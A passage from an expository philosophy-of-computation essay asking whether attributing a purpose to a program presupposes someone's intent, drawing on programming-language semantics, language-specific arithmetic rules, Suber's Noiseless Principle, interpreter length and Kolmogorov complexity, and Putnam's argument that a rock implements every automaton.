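# Does judging what a program is for depend on assumptions about its semantics?

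## What has to be settled before a program can be said to have a purpose

A computer program is a finite text, or some other finite pattern, that counts as instructions in some language. People often say what a program is for, such as blocking nuisance calls or working out the payroll. Philosophers of computation ask what such statements depend on. The same string of characters can be a set of instructions in one language and nonsense in another, so anyone who says what a program is for has already decided which language to read it in and what its symbols mean. If someone's intentions guided that decision, the purpose a reader reports may be one that she or someone before her brought to the program.

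The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, describes a small case. Someone comes across a program scribbled on a piece of paper, in a language she does not know. In slightly altered notation, it runs:

```
input a, b
r := a mod b
while r ≠ 0 do
    a := b;  b := r;  r := a mod b
output b
```

She wonders what it does, finds a way to run it online and tries various pairs of numbers. After a while she hypothesizes that the output is always the greatest common divisor of the inputs, the largest number that divides both. For 48 and 18, the output is 6.

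A few test runs are not enough to establish what a program is for. That depends on which language its text is written in, what the text computes under that language's rules, what its author meant it to compute, who wanted that result and for what purpose, and whether the system that runs the program has any aims of its own.

The answers can diverge even for a program this short. Suppose someone enters 5 and 0. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor is 5. The program first computes the remainder of 5 divided by 0. In many languages that is an error and the run stops. Some languages define this remainder as 5, so the program goes through the loop once and correctly outputs 5. The same text therefore has a fault in some languages but not in others. If its author never meant anyone to enter 0, it arguably has no fault in any of them. None of this bears on whether the author wanted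 to simplify fractions or set homework.

### What a language adds to a text

The syntax of a language consists of the rules for which strings of characters count as its programs. Its semantics consists of the rules for what each expression does or stands for. An interpreter is a procedure that carries out a program written in one language on a given machine, while a compiler first translates the whole program into the machine's own code. A specification is a description that someone treats as the standard a program must meet. The definition of the greatest common divisor is a specification only if someone treats it that way. The finder of the slip treats it as a theory about the program, which she would drop if a test run contradicted it. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out, and what it takes for a physical system to stand in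 that relation is a separate problem.

Programmers managed for a while without much semantics. In *The Philosophy of Computer Languages*, White (2002) quotes the leader of the team behind Fortran, which dates from 1954, as saying "we simply made up the language as we went along." According to White, without some semantics nobody could easily say what counted as a correct implementation of a language. Two compilers might make the same program behave differently, and there would be no standard beyond the compilers themselves for deciding which was correct.

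From the 1960s onwards, computer scientists developed several styles of semantics, including operational semantics, which gives rules of execution, and denotational semantics, which assigns a mathematical object to every expression. McCusker's course notes, *Semantics of Programming Languages* (2004), apply both to a toy language of sums. In the expression `(3 + (2 + 1))`, the marks `3`, `2` and `1` are numerals, which are pieces of text that stand for the numbers 3, 2 and 1.

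The operational version needs two rules. Write E ⇓ n for "the expression E evaluates to the numeral n".

- Every numeral evaluates to itself: n ⇓ n.
- If E₁ ⇓ n₁ and E₂ ⇓ n₂, then (E₁ + E₂) ⇓ n₃, where n₃ is the numeral for the sum.

The first rule gives `2` ⇓ `2` and `1` ⇓ `1`, so the second gives `(2 + 1)` ⇓ `3`. The first rule also gives `3` ⇓ `3`, so applying the second again gives `(3 + (2 + 1))` ⇓ `6`. A finer-grained variant takes one step at a time, from `(3 + (2 + 1))` to `(3 + 3)` to `6`, and also specifies which part of a sum a machine must work out first.

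The denotational version has no steps of execution. It defines a function M that takes each expression to a number:

- M(n) is the number that the numeral n stands for.
- M((E₁ + E₂)) = M(E₁) + M(E₂).

So M(`(3 + (2 + 1))`) = M(`3`) + M(`(2 + 1)`) = 3 + (2 + 1) = 6. M interprets the written plus sign as the operation of addition, so the result is a number rather than a piece of text. McCusker states a theorem that the two styles agree throughout this language, meaning that M(E) is the number n exactly when E evaluates to the numeral for n.

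Both versions assume a link between numerals and numbers, which McCusker mentions even though it looks obvious. Someone who wanted a semantics in which `3` denoted 918 would have to say so, and strictly speaking, so does someone who wants `3` to denote 3. The paper that launched the denotational style, Scott and Strachey (1971), *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, spells out the link for binary numerals. `0` denotes 0 and `1` denotes 1; appending `0` to a numeral doubles its value, and appending `1` doubles the value and adds one. Under those rules `1101` denotes thirteen, whereas under the decimal rules taught at school it denotes one thousand one hundred and one.

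For a program like the one on the slip, both styles need the notion of a state, which records the current value of each variable. Turner gives the operational rules in plain words in a second essay, *Programming Languages as Mathematical Theories*. Executing x := E in a state gives x the value that E has in that state and changes nothing else. Executing a loop begins with a test of its condition. If the condition is true, the body is executed and then the whole loop is executed again from the new state; if it is false, the state is left as it is. Starting from 48 and 18, the first assignment makes r 12. The first pass of the loop leaves a, b and r at 18, 12 and 6, the second leaves them at 12, 6 and 0, and the program outputs 6. On the denotational account, each command denotes a function from states to states, and the whole program denotes a function that takes the pair 48 and 18 to 6. Another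 text that computed the same outputs from the same inputs by different steps would denote the same function from inputs to outputs.

These rules describe an abstract machine, and Turner thinks they have to. If the meaning of x := 10 were whatever some physical computer does on receiving it, a computer that put 28 into y instead would not be malfunctioning, because there would be no standard to judge it by. Semantics supplies that standard. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, lists its everyday uses as building portable implementations of languages and specifying and testing properties of programs. The historian Astarte (2025), in *Conceptualising Programming Language Semantics*, calls it a method for establishing the "intended meanings" of programs. The word "intended" raises a philosophical problem, because intended meanings have to be intended by someone.

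### From intention to execution

Philosophers of computer science often divide a computational system into levels of abstraction, from what somebody wants at the top to what the hardware does at the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists six levels, due to Giuseppe Primiero. For the program on the slip, the levels might look like this.

| Level | The program on the slip |
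|---|---|
| Intention | Someone wants fractions in lowest terms |
| Specification | The output must be the largest number that divides both inputs |
| Algorithm | Euclid's method: keep replacing the pair by its second number and the remainder, until the remainder is 0 |
| High-level code | The text on the slip |
| Machine code | The processor instructions that a compiler produces from that text |
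| Execution | The physical events of a particular run |

Each level sets the standard for the one beneath it. The algorithm is correct if it meets the specification, the code is correct if it expresses the algorithm, and so on down. Each level also leaves choices open at the next, since many algorithms can meet one specification and many programs can express one algorithm.

An engineer works down this list and knows at each step what she has to satisfy, but someone who finds the slip has only the code and has to work up. The finder would have to invent the first line of the table, because nothing on the paper mentions fractions. She can make a better guess at the specification, but it is still a guess, because the same code also meets the weaker requirement that its output divide both inputs, and that may have been the only requirement. A mathematician can prove that code meets a specification,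 and a tester can check a run, but the last step up, verifying that the specification matches what the client wanted, would require access to the mental states of the people involved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Three senses of intent

The question "What is it for?" can be about people, about the thing itself, or about aims the thing has. Philosophers use different words for these, and confusing them makes the argument below easy to misjudge.

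Designer's intent is what the maker or user of a system wants it to do. Function is what a thing is for, whether design, use or natural selection fixed it. A heart's function is to pump blood, although nobody designed hearts. A system's own goal is an aim that someone attributes to the system itself, apart from what its maker wanted. For example, a chess program's developer may have wanted to sell copies, while its opponents say that the program is trying to capture their queen.

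The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two main positions in the dispute over how function relates to a designer's intent. Causal theories identify a thing's function with its physical capacities. This works for hearts, but if an app that should block call centres starts blocking the owner's friends, a causal theory implies that it has acquired a new function, whereas we would say it has broken. A phone that warms up during a long call would also have heating among its functions. Intentional theories tie function to what the designer or user wants, so they can distinguish faults from features and side effects from purposes. It is less clear on these theories whether the function is in the artefact or in somebody's head. Starting from an intentional theory makes every artefact's function depend on intent, without any argument about semantics. To find out whether semantics adds anything,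 we therefore have to leave open whether that theory is correct.

A program may also have no purpose. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, argues that a program doesn't have to name a goal G that its steps A are meant to reach, and that a bare "do A" is enough. On his view, a text that performs arbitrary, unrelated sums on its input is still a program. Whoever executes a program doesn't need to know G either. Rapaport recalls following an assistant's instructions to type numbers into two cells of a spreadsheet and click on them in a third, without knowing that he was adding. Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, argues by contrast that we seem to need the programmer's purpose to tell a good run from a crash, if only because some programmers deliberately make their programs crash as a way to exit.

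The two views are less opposed than they look. A text can qualify as a program without any G, even if nobody can call one of its runs a failure until a G is supplied.

### The argument from semantics

With these distinctions in place, the suspicion about purpose can take the form of an argument:

1. To say what a program is for is to say something about its behaviour, actual or desired, and a program has behaviour only under a semantics.
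2. Neither the text of the program nor the physics of the machine that runs it fixes the semantics.
3. Whoever does fix the semantics relies on an intent.
4. So whoever says what a program is for presupposes an intent.

Turner gives a reason for premise 1. Syntax alone cannot settle whether a program meets the specification "compute the factorial". He repeats the point in *Programming languages as technical artifacts*, where he writes that the "naked strings" of a language do not determine whether a program is correct.

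For texts, premise 2 draws on Suber's Noiseless Principle, which holds that for any finite pattern, a clever enough person could devise a language in which that pattern is a meaningful program. The counterpart for machines starts from very permissive accounts of physical computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that on these accounts, even a rock warming in the morning sun would count as computing. This causes no trouble in ordinary practice. White observes that people who use a computer to solve a real problem generally know what their expressions stand for, because they set things up that way. The finder of the slip had no part in the setup and so lacks this knowledge.

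White's remark also points towards premise 3. Turner argues that even the person who writes a language's first compiler has "semantic intentions". He quotes Saul Kripke's observation that a programmer could exploit the fact that wires melt, so that a machine that is broken for one person works perfectly for another. Premise 3 does not specify whose intent matters. It could be that of the language's designer, the program's author or the reader, and their intentions may differ.

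A reader judging a program's purpose has to consider premise 2 when she chooses a language, when she decides which physical states of a machine count as symbols, and when she gives those symbols meanings. Premise 1 is open to challenge when she separates purpose from error, and when an observer infers a goal from behaviour alone, without reading any code. She tests premise 3 when she checks for circularity by asking whether the semantics she chose already contained the intent she claims to have found. Limiting which languages and interpretations are allowed would change premise 2, and therefore how much of the conclusion still holds.

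## Choosing the language in which to read a program

The text `7-3-2` evaluates to 2 in Python and to 6 in APL. The digits and the minus sign mean the same in both languages, but the subtractions happen in a different order. Python groups operators of equal rank from left to right, according to the precedence table in its documentation, so it computes (7 − 3) − 2. APL evaluates from right to left unless parentheses change the order, so it computes 7 − (3 − 2). The APL rule covers every operation, with no priority for multiplication. In Dyalog's *Expressions*, a manual page for one version of APL, `2×3-1` comes to 4, whereas doing the multiplication first would give 5.

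In *Conventions Governing Order of Evaluation* (1966), Iverson gave his reasons for APL's order of evaluation, in which `7-3-2` means 7 − (3 − 2). When he asked students and colleagues how they read ordinary formulas without parentheses, they disagreed. He also liked that, under his rule, a series of subtractions gives an alternating sum, here 7 − 3 + 2. The alternating sum of a number's digits shows whether 11 divides the number. In APL `1-3-2` is 0, and 132 is 12 × 11. For three-digit numbers, the sum also equals the remainder on division by 11, up to a multiple of 11. For example, `7-3-2` is 6, and 732 leaves a remainder of 6. Someone who finds `7-3-2` on a scrap of paper could therefore read it as a calculation of somebody's change or, in APL, as a check on whether 11 divides 732.

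Remainders cause a similar disagreement. The expression `-7 % 3`, the remainder of −7 divided by 3, is −1 in C and 2 in Python. The exact quotient is −2⅓, which C rounds towards zero to −2 and Python rounds down to −3. Three times −2 is −6, which leaves −1, and three times −3 is −9, which leaves 2. The Python documentation's *Binary arithmetic operations* and GNU's *Division and Remainder*, part of a manual for C, give the same equation, in which the divisor times the rounded quotient, plus the remainder, equals the number being divided. Both answers satisfy it, so it gives no reason to prefer either language.

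The program on the slip of paper, which seemed to compute greatest common divisors, also uses remainders. With inputs −6 and 4, Python's rule gives remainders of 2 and then 0, so the program outputs 2. C's rule gives −2 and then 0, so it outputs −2. With inputs 6 and −4, Python's rule leads to −2 and C's to 2.

| Inputs | Output under Python's rule | Output under C's rule |
|---|---|---|
| −6 and 4 | 2 | −2 |
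| 6 and −4 | −2 | 2 |

The greatest common divisor is 2 in both rows, so each language violates the specification in one of them. A finder who was already convinced that the program computes greatest common divisors might test −6 and 4 and conclude that the language was something like Python, or test 6 and −4 and conclude that it was something like C. In either case, she would be inferring the language from her guess about the program's purpose.

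### Whose purposes shape a language

Knowing which language a program is written in isn't always enough to determine what it computes. In *Specify truncation for signed integer division*, a proposal to the C standards committee, Gwyn (1996) explains that the 1989 standard let each compiler round an inexact quotient up or down when either operand was negative, as long as the remainder was consistent with it. So `-7 % 3` could be −1 with one correct compiler and 2 with another. The original aim seems to have been speed, since compilers could use the processor's own division instruction without adding code for special cases. The committee accepted the argument that this unpleasantly surprised people coming from Fortran, where quotients always round towards zero, and that a fixed rule would add negligible overhead. Since the 1999 standard, −1 has been the only correct answer in C.

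Python changed one of its division rules as well. In early versions, `1/2` was 0, because dividing two whole numbers gave a whole number, while `1.0/2.0` was 0.5. Zadka and van Rossum (2001), in *PEP 238*, proposed that `/` should mean ordinary division from Python 3, and called the old rule "a real design bug". They worried that an author might test a numerical routine only with decimals, and that a user might later enter a whole number and get a wrong result. Calling a language's rule a bug requires some idea of what the language is for.

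Somebody chose each of these rules for a purpose, whether speed, easier porting from Fortran or reliable numerical routines. But the purposes behind a language's rules determine almost nothing about what programs written in it are for. For example, the C committee's wish to please Fortran programmers has no bearing on whether a given C program does payroll or plays chess.

The purpose of a particular program does sometimes affect the choice of semantics. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle discusses a short Java procedure that takes an integer i and returns i + 1. One would like to prove that it always returns the next larger integer. This is true for mathematical integers but false for Java's ordinary integers, which stop at 2,147,483,647, where adding 1 gives −2,147,483,648. Most tools for proving programs correct nevertheless let the user work with mathematical integers. Hähnle justifies this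 on the grounds that people intend such procedures for inputs on which the two kinds of integer agree. He concludes that the choice of a semantic model is relative to a purpose.

This supports premise 3 of the argument from semantics (that whoever fixes the semantics relies on an intent) better than the history of C or Python does. The person doing the proof considers what the procedure is for and then chooses the integers to suit that purpose. But she can still consult Java's official semantics, and she knows she has departed from it.

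### Suber's argument that any pattern can be a program

Python, C and APL existed before the text in question, but Suber also allows languages that could be devised afterwards. He starts by defining software as simply pattern, then looks for a qualification that would exclude noise. The obstacle is his Noiseless Principle, which holds that for any finite pattern, some language could be devised that makes it a meaningful program. The principle covers even the pattern on a randomly magnetised disk. To keep it from being trivial, he excludes programs that do the same thing whatever their input, since anyone could turn noise into one of those.

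On this view, a pattern is noise only relative to conventions it doesn't fit. Suber claims that every pattern, including the arrangement of a dirty ashtray and the commas in the first edition of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, has indefinitely many meanings under different conventions. How to get from an ashtray to a string of symbols is a separate problem, to which a theorem of Hilary Putnam's about physical systems is relevant. Suber writes that the purpose of such a program "is by no means inherent in the pattern."

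Suber has two objections to the reply that software has to be executable and noise isn't. The first is that we would then need to know what makes a pattern executable. We call a word processor software even while its disk sits in a drawer, so "executable" can't mean "running now". It must mean something like "could run", and a program might fail to run because nobody has compiled it, it is full of bugs, or it needs more memory than any existing machine has. Suber sees only differences of degree between these cases and a random string that still needs a suitable language and machine. If the Noiseless Principle is true, every finite pattern could run in this sense.

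His second objection is that noise does execute, only badly. A computer told to run a file of random bits will probably crash at once. But to crash it, the bits must have had a physical effect, perhaps locking the keyboard or changing the screen. Suber compares the file to a key jammed in the wrong lock, which is still a key. He also thinks that philosophers of art and law have long made the mistake of defining bad art as non-art and bad law as non-law, and he doesn't want to repeat it with software.

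He finds some content in the idea that a machine must be able to read a program. The pattern needs a suitable material form, such as magnetism for a disk drive, and it must be in a language the machine can use. Random bits on a disk meet the first condition, and whether they meet the second depends on the language. He says a program that meets both conditions is unquestionably software, even if it adds 2 and 2 to get 5.

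The programmer's purpose seems to distinguish a good run from a crash, but Suber hesitates to settle on that answer because he wants to allow for programs without programmers. If the patterns in a brain are a program, brain damage looks like faulty execution, even though nobody wrote the program.

Suber returns to the problem when he asks why we regard two different patterns as the same program. Translating a program into another language changes nearly all its bits, yet we often say that it is still the same program. Suber explains this by saying that people made both versions for the same purpose. Purpose might then be a second ingredient of software, independent of pattern. It might instead arise from pattern, if syntax gives rise to semantics in general, which he calls the Pythagorean Principle. Either way, we can say that good runs are the ones that fulfil the purpose. Without purpose,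 he thinks, any line between good runs and crashes would be arbitrary, such as defining a crash as a run that lasts less than five seconds.

Suber never chooses between the two options. He notes that the Pythagorean Principle would be compatible with his view, but doesn't assert it. He is also willing to drop the distinction between good and bad runs from the definition of software, and to count crashes as executions. The list of unanswered questions at the end of his essay includes "What is purpose?" and whether programmers' purposes reduce to syntax.

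So the essay supports premise 2, that a text does not fix its own semantics, but it doesn't establish that judging a program's purpose presupposes an intent. Suber claims only that we need a purpose if we want a non-arbitrary line between good and bad runs. Even that seems too strong, because a language's semantics already supplies a non-arbitrary line between runs in which the machine followed the rules and runs in which it didn't. If the rules say that dividing by zero stops the program, a machine that stops when it divides by zero has run the program correctly, even if the user is unhappy with the result. We can draw this line without knowing the programmer's purpose, though it doesn't tell us which runs are useful, which is probably what Suber had in mind.

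### Measuring what the interpreter contributes

According to the Noiseless Principle, a suitable language exists for every finite pattern, but the principle doesn't specify how much of the resulting program's behaviour comes from the pattern and how much from the person who devised the language. The length of the interpreter can be used to estimate this roughly. The derivation below does not come from a published source, but it needs only elementary counting and one standard idea from the theory of computation.

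We fix a reference machine U that reads strings of 0s and 1s and can run any program if it has a suitable interpreter. An interpreter is a binary string p. Given p, a program text s and an input x, U either produces an output or runs forever. The meaning of s under p is the function that takes each input x to U's output, if there is one.

There is one binary string of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. The number of interpreters of at most k bits is therefore

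1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

Each interpreter gives the string s at most one meaning, so with k = 10, s can have at most 2,047 meanings. It probably has far fewer, because many interpreters will crash or duplicate one another.

That is a small number compared with the number of things one might want a program to do. For example, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways for a program to answer yes or no to each of the sixteen four-bit inputs. Interpreters of at most ten bits can make s answer in no more than about 3% of those ways. Even interpreters of up to fifteen bits number only 65,535, one too few to cover every way. A single string can mean anything only if the interpreter can be any length.

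We can also ask how long an interpreter has to be to produce one particular meaning. Let f be the function that the reader wants s to compute. Write K(f | s) for the length of the shortest program with which U computes f when it has s available as well as the input. Suppose that an interpreter p makes s compute f. Then "run p on s and the input" is itself a way to compute f when s is available. Its length is the length of p plus some constant c, for the fixed instructions that tell U to run one string on another. It can't be shorter than the shortest way, so

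length of p ≥ K(f | s) − c.

If s is already a program for f in the machine's own code, K(f | s) is tiny, and the interpreter may do little more than pass s through. If s doesn't help compute f, the interpreter must be about as long as a complete program for f. A very short s can never help much, because adding a copy of s to the interpreter gives a complete program for f that is only a few bits longer.

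Take the two-character text `01`, and suppose that someone announces that it sorts lists. Here is an interpreter that makes this true:

```
read the program text s and the list L
if s = "01":
    while some neighbours in L are out of order:
        swap the first such pair
    output L
if s = "10":
    output L backwards
otherwise:
    stop with an error
```

Given `01` and the list 3, 1, 2, the machine swaps 3 and 1, then swaps 3 and 2, and outputs 1, 2, 3. The program satisfies Suber's condition, since its behaviour depends on its input. But the interpreter supplies every comparison and swap. `01` only selects an item from a menu, and if we exchanged the labels `01` and `10`, the same text would reverse lists instead.

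In a general-purpose language with loops, comparisons and assignments, by contrast, sorting a list requires someone to write something like the loop above in the program text. The same interpreter could also run the greatest-common-divisor program. If we delete the program text, we also delete the sorting procedure.

A reading can be legitimate even when the interpreter supplies the procedure. In Python, the short text `sorted(x)` sorts a list using a built-in procedure defined elsewhere, and nobody thinks this is cheating. Python's developers provided the function before the programmer wrote her line, and she chose the word because of what it does in Python. The person who announced that `01` sorts lists started with the sorting and then attached it to an existing text. The length of the interpreter doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is the same whether the interpreter or the text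 came first.

A long interpreter doesn't show that the text contributes little. An interpreter for a practical language is usually far longer than a sorting routine because it has to handle everything else that people write in the language. The inequality gives the minimum that the interpreter must contain, and a real interpreter may contain much more. The inequality also concerns only procedures, and even when the text contains the whole sorting procedure, we don't know why anyone wanted sorted lists.

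### The choice of reference machine

All these lengths depend on U. The standard defence of measuring information by program length is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. According to the theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

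|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof relies on U being universal, which means it can run an interpreter for V. Placing that interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program that makes U output x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The theorem also holds for the complexity of functions, by the same proof.

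The theorem is useful because the constant does not depend on x. If two machines can each simulate the other with an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the complexities they assign to a string differ by at most 0.1% when its complexity is a million bits. But the constant depends on the two machines and has no upper limit. The program on the slip has about eighty characters, or some 650 bits at eight bits each, so a constant of 1,000 bits is larger than the whole program.

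Someone who wants sorting to look simple can exploit this. Let V be a machine that looks at the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V sorts its input, and if it is 1, V runs the remaining bits as U would. V is universal, because it can run any program for U with one extra bit in front. Suppose that the shortest sorting program for U takes 300 bits. On V, sorting takes one bit, because the sorting procedure is built into the machine. The theorem still holds, because U needs an interpreter of at least 299 bits to imitate V.

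So we have to choose a reference machine before we can say how much of a program's meaning its language contributes. Choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a language, so the original question arises again. In this example there is some reason to distrust V, since U needs at least 299 extra bits to imitate V and V needs only one to imitate U. But anyone who rejects V for that reason is relying on a preference for simple machines, and we would need a separate argument to show that simplicity is a proper limit on interpretations.

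The measurement is still useful despite the regress. Once two people agree on a reference machine that neither of them built for this case, one can show the other that the interpreter contained the sorting procedure. The choice of machine matters most for short texts with simple jobs, such as a slip of paper with five lines on it.

### Compilers, standards and mistakes

Suppose the finder learns that her text is in C. Something must determine C's rules, and the most obvious candidates are the compilers people use and a standard outside them. In *Integer Division*, a message to an online discussion group about C, Cottrell (1986) jokingly defined `%` as whatever the computer's divide instruction leaves in its remainder register. If we took the joke seriously, the machine would determine the meaning of the language.

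Turner objects that a machine could never malfunction if its own behaviour were the standard of correctness, and this objection applies here too. In *Programming languages as technical artifacts* he adds some odd consequences: 13 × 74 might be 16 on a faulty machine, and a power cut could change the meaning of a program. Likewise, if a compiler's behaviour defined the language, the compiler could not have a bug.

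In *Miscompilation of remainder expressions* (Haley, 2007), an exchange on the mailing list of the C and C++ compiler GCC, two developers judged the same operation by different language standards. One suggested that the sign of a remainder was up to the compiler. Haley answered that this had stopped being true in C with the 1999 standard. The other developer said that he had the 2003 C++ standard in mind. Haley looked it up and found that C++ had not yet made the change, although a footnote favoured rounding towards zero. Neither proposed settling the question by running the compiler.

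Turner argues that a compiler can't define a language just by translating it into another one. We can learn what a program means from its translation only if we know what the target language means, and we also have to understand the language in which the translator is written. At some point there must be rules that aren't just another translation.

A more practical objection is that few programmers learn a language from its official definition. Turner notes that the Java reference manual is almost 600 pages long. People instead try commands on a machine until they work out what the commands do, as the finder of the slip did. Turner accepts that one might discover a language's rules this way, but thinks the objection confuses how we find out what a language means with what gives it that meaning. If the machine gave 16 for 13 × 74 tomorrow, someone whose rules were only a theory about the machine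 would have to revise her theory of multiplication.

She could instead decide to treat her theory as a specification. From then on, if the machine's behavior did not match the rules, she would count the mismatch as a fault in the machine, although neither the rules nor the machine had changed.

The old C standard let the results of division and remainder for negative numbers vary by machine, but only within limits, so it is a weaker counterexample than it looks. A compiler could make `-7 % 3` either −1 or 2, depending on how it rounded the quotient, but 5 would have been wrong. Compiler makers could also narrow the choice. The manual for DEC's C compiler notes that the standard provides no portable semantics for division and remainder, then lists the compiler's own rules. One is that a remainder has the sign of the first number whenever either number is negative. For users of that compiler,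 2 would have been a bug, even though the standard allowed it.

Turner's argument shows that correctness needs a standard other than the behaviour under assessment. He also says that a standard gets its authority from someone's intention to hold the machine to it. This supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because the intention he means is only to let the standard's rules govern the machine. The rules themselves are public and mathematical. He doesn't think they are in anybody's head, because he accepts Kripke's argument that nothing in a person's mental history settles whether she meant addition or "quus", a function that matches addition only up to certain numbers. Someone can therefore intend the rules of C to govern a machine without any idea of what a particular C program is for.

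With an established language, then, the intent behind the semantics can be completely separate from the purpose of the program. The two are connected when a reader devises a language to suit a text she has already found. In Turner's example, a person finds a log in a field and decides to use it as a doorstop. Nobody made the log to hold doors, but from then on the notion of a doorstop determines whether it works. The same could be said of a reader who decides that `01` means "sort the list". By that standard, a machine that reversed the list would have made a mistake. The reader already had the purpose of sorting lists when she chose the language.

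## Choosing which physical states count as symbols

Whoever found the slip of paper could at least see where one character stopped and the next began. Suppose she finds a warm, sealed metal box instead, with a few wires coming out of it. Before she can ask what language its program is in, she has to decide which of its physical states count as symbols. They might be the voltages on the wires or the temperatures of the casing. She also has to decide which states count as the same symbol, because the box can be in far more physical states than any program has symbols. For example, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts on a wire may well count as the same symbol.

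If she can make these decisions however she likes, she can find any program she likes in the box, and whatever she says about the program's purpose will come from her own choices. So it matters what limits these decisions have, and whether anyone can state those limits without mentioning a purpose.

### The simple mapping account

The least demanding account of implementation goes back to papers by Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the simple mapping account. A physical system performs a computation if there is a mapping f from its physical states to the states of the computation that meets one condition:

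- Whenever the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = s₁, and the computation goes from s₁ to s₂, the system next goes into a physical state q with f(q) = s₂.

The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the early morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if it starts from 0 and each output becomes its next input, it produces 0101. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the warming rock goes through the same sequence. On the simple mapping account, the rock therefore computes 0101.

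Most people would say that the rock is only getting warmer. But the account requires nothing beyond a mapping, and this is one.

### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued for a general result of this kind. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. According to Putnam, every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which includes nearly everything. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes much of the proof, and Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, works through it with four segments of time. It goes like this:

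1. Take a rock and a stretch of time. The rock's total state at a moment specifies its physical make-up in perfect detail. Putnam argues that no total state occurs twice, because radiation and gravity from outside act on the rock like a clock that never repeats itself.
2. Cut the time into four segments. Let r₁ be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first segment, and define r₂, r₃ and r₄ in the same way. Since no total state recurs, the sets do not overlap.
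3. Choose an automaton and write out its run. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, that alternate, so the run is A, B, A, B.
4. Join the sets with "or". Let the physical state a be "r₁ or r₃", and let b be "r₂ or r₄".
5. Map a to A and b to B.

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, which matches the run. The method doesn't depend on the alternating rule. A two-state automaton without inputs can have only four rules, since each state can lead to either A or B, and the same four segments fit every rule.

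| Rule | Run | What counts as A | What counts as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alternate | A B A B | r₁ or r₃ | r₂ or r₄ |
| Both states lead to B | A B B B | r₁ | r₂ or r₃ or r₄ |
| Both states lead to A | B A A A | r₂ or r₃ or r₄ | r₁ |
| Each state leads to itself | A A A A | r₁ or r₂ or r₃ or r₄ | nothing |

Sprevak argues against blaming the use of "or" to join unlike physical states, because joining them is often legitimate. Countless microscopic arrangements give a rock the same thermal energy, and a state of an ordinary computer can consist of signals in different components at different times. Chalmers also doesn't base his case on a ban on unnatural states, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would be suitable for this purpose.

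The As and Bs come from the person filling in the table, who has to work out the second column before filling in the last two. The rock supplies only four distinguishable episodes in a fixed order. The person does the computation, much as the interpreter did all the sorting when the text `01` "sorted" a list. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) shows this with a general version of the proof. If we can group a system's physical states into as many types as the automaton has states, we can pair them off and copy the automaton's transitions across, so all we need to know about the rock is how many states it has.

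Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every sufficiently complex physical system performs every computation. Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a pail of water might briefly run a human mind's program by chance, and John Searle, who holds that syntax exists only relative to an observer, later claimed that his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Curtis-Trudel describes what we would lose if unlimited pancomputationalism were true in a damaging sense. If a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort n digits, we might explain this by saying that it uses selection sort. But if the laptop uses every sorting method at once, it also uses mergesort, which would take time proportional to n log n, so we can no longer explain the laptop's speed by naming the method it uses. Similarly, if the metal box runs every program, we learn nothing about it from being told that it runs a particular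 one.

### Adding inputs and outputs

The box has wires, though, and Putnam conceded that inputs and outputs make a difference. His result for automata that have them is weaker. He claims only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers uses two machines to show how much this would still allow. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other checks whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second.

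How much a requirement on inputs and outputs rules out depends on which physical states may count as inputs and outputs. Sprevak points out that if any mapping is allowed, the requirement rules out almost nothing. A thin layer at the surface of the rock is itself a physical system that never repeats a state, so Putnam's method works on it too. But if the inputs must be key presses and the outputs must be written text, a brick wall is not a word processor.

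Someone has to specify which physical events count as key presses. Chalmers, summarising Putnam, writes that the restrictions on inputs and outputs generally depend on our purposes. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer, 2019) makes a similar point about a vending machine. An engineer can describe it as an automaton whose inputs are real coins and whose outputs are real cans of Coke, but she is then adding part of an intended interpretation, which reflects what certain people care about. The mathematics of automata would apply equally well to flasks of vodka.

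This gives some support to premise 3 of the argument from semantics, that whoever fixes the semantics relies on an intent, but the intent can be very general. The finder of the box probably focuses on the wires because she guesses that someone meant them to carry signals. She can guess this without any idea whether the box does payroll or opens a garage door.

### Copeland's ban on fitting the mapping afterwards

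In 1996 Jack Copeland objected that people construct mappings like Putnam's only after they already have the computation. Putnam picks the automaton first and then defines the rock's physical states to fit it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Copeland's view, to give a genuine description we must first identify the system's physical states and transitions, and then assign computational labels to them. Those labels must stay fixed while we use the computational description to predict later states.

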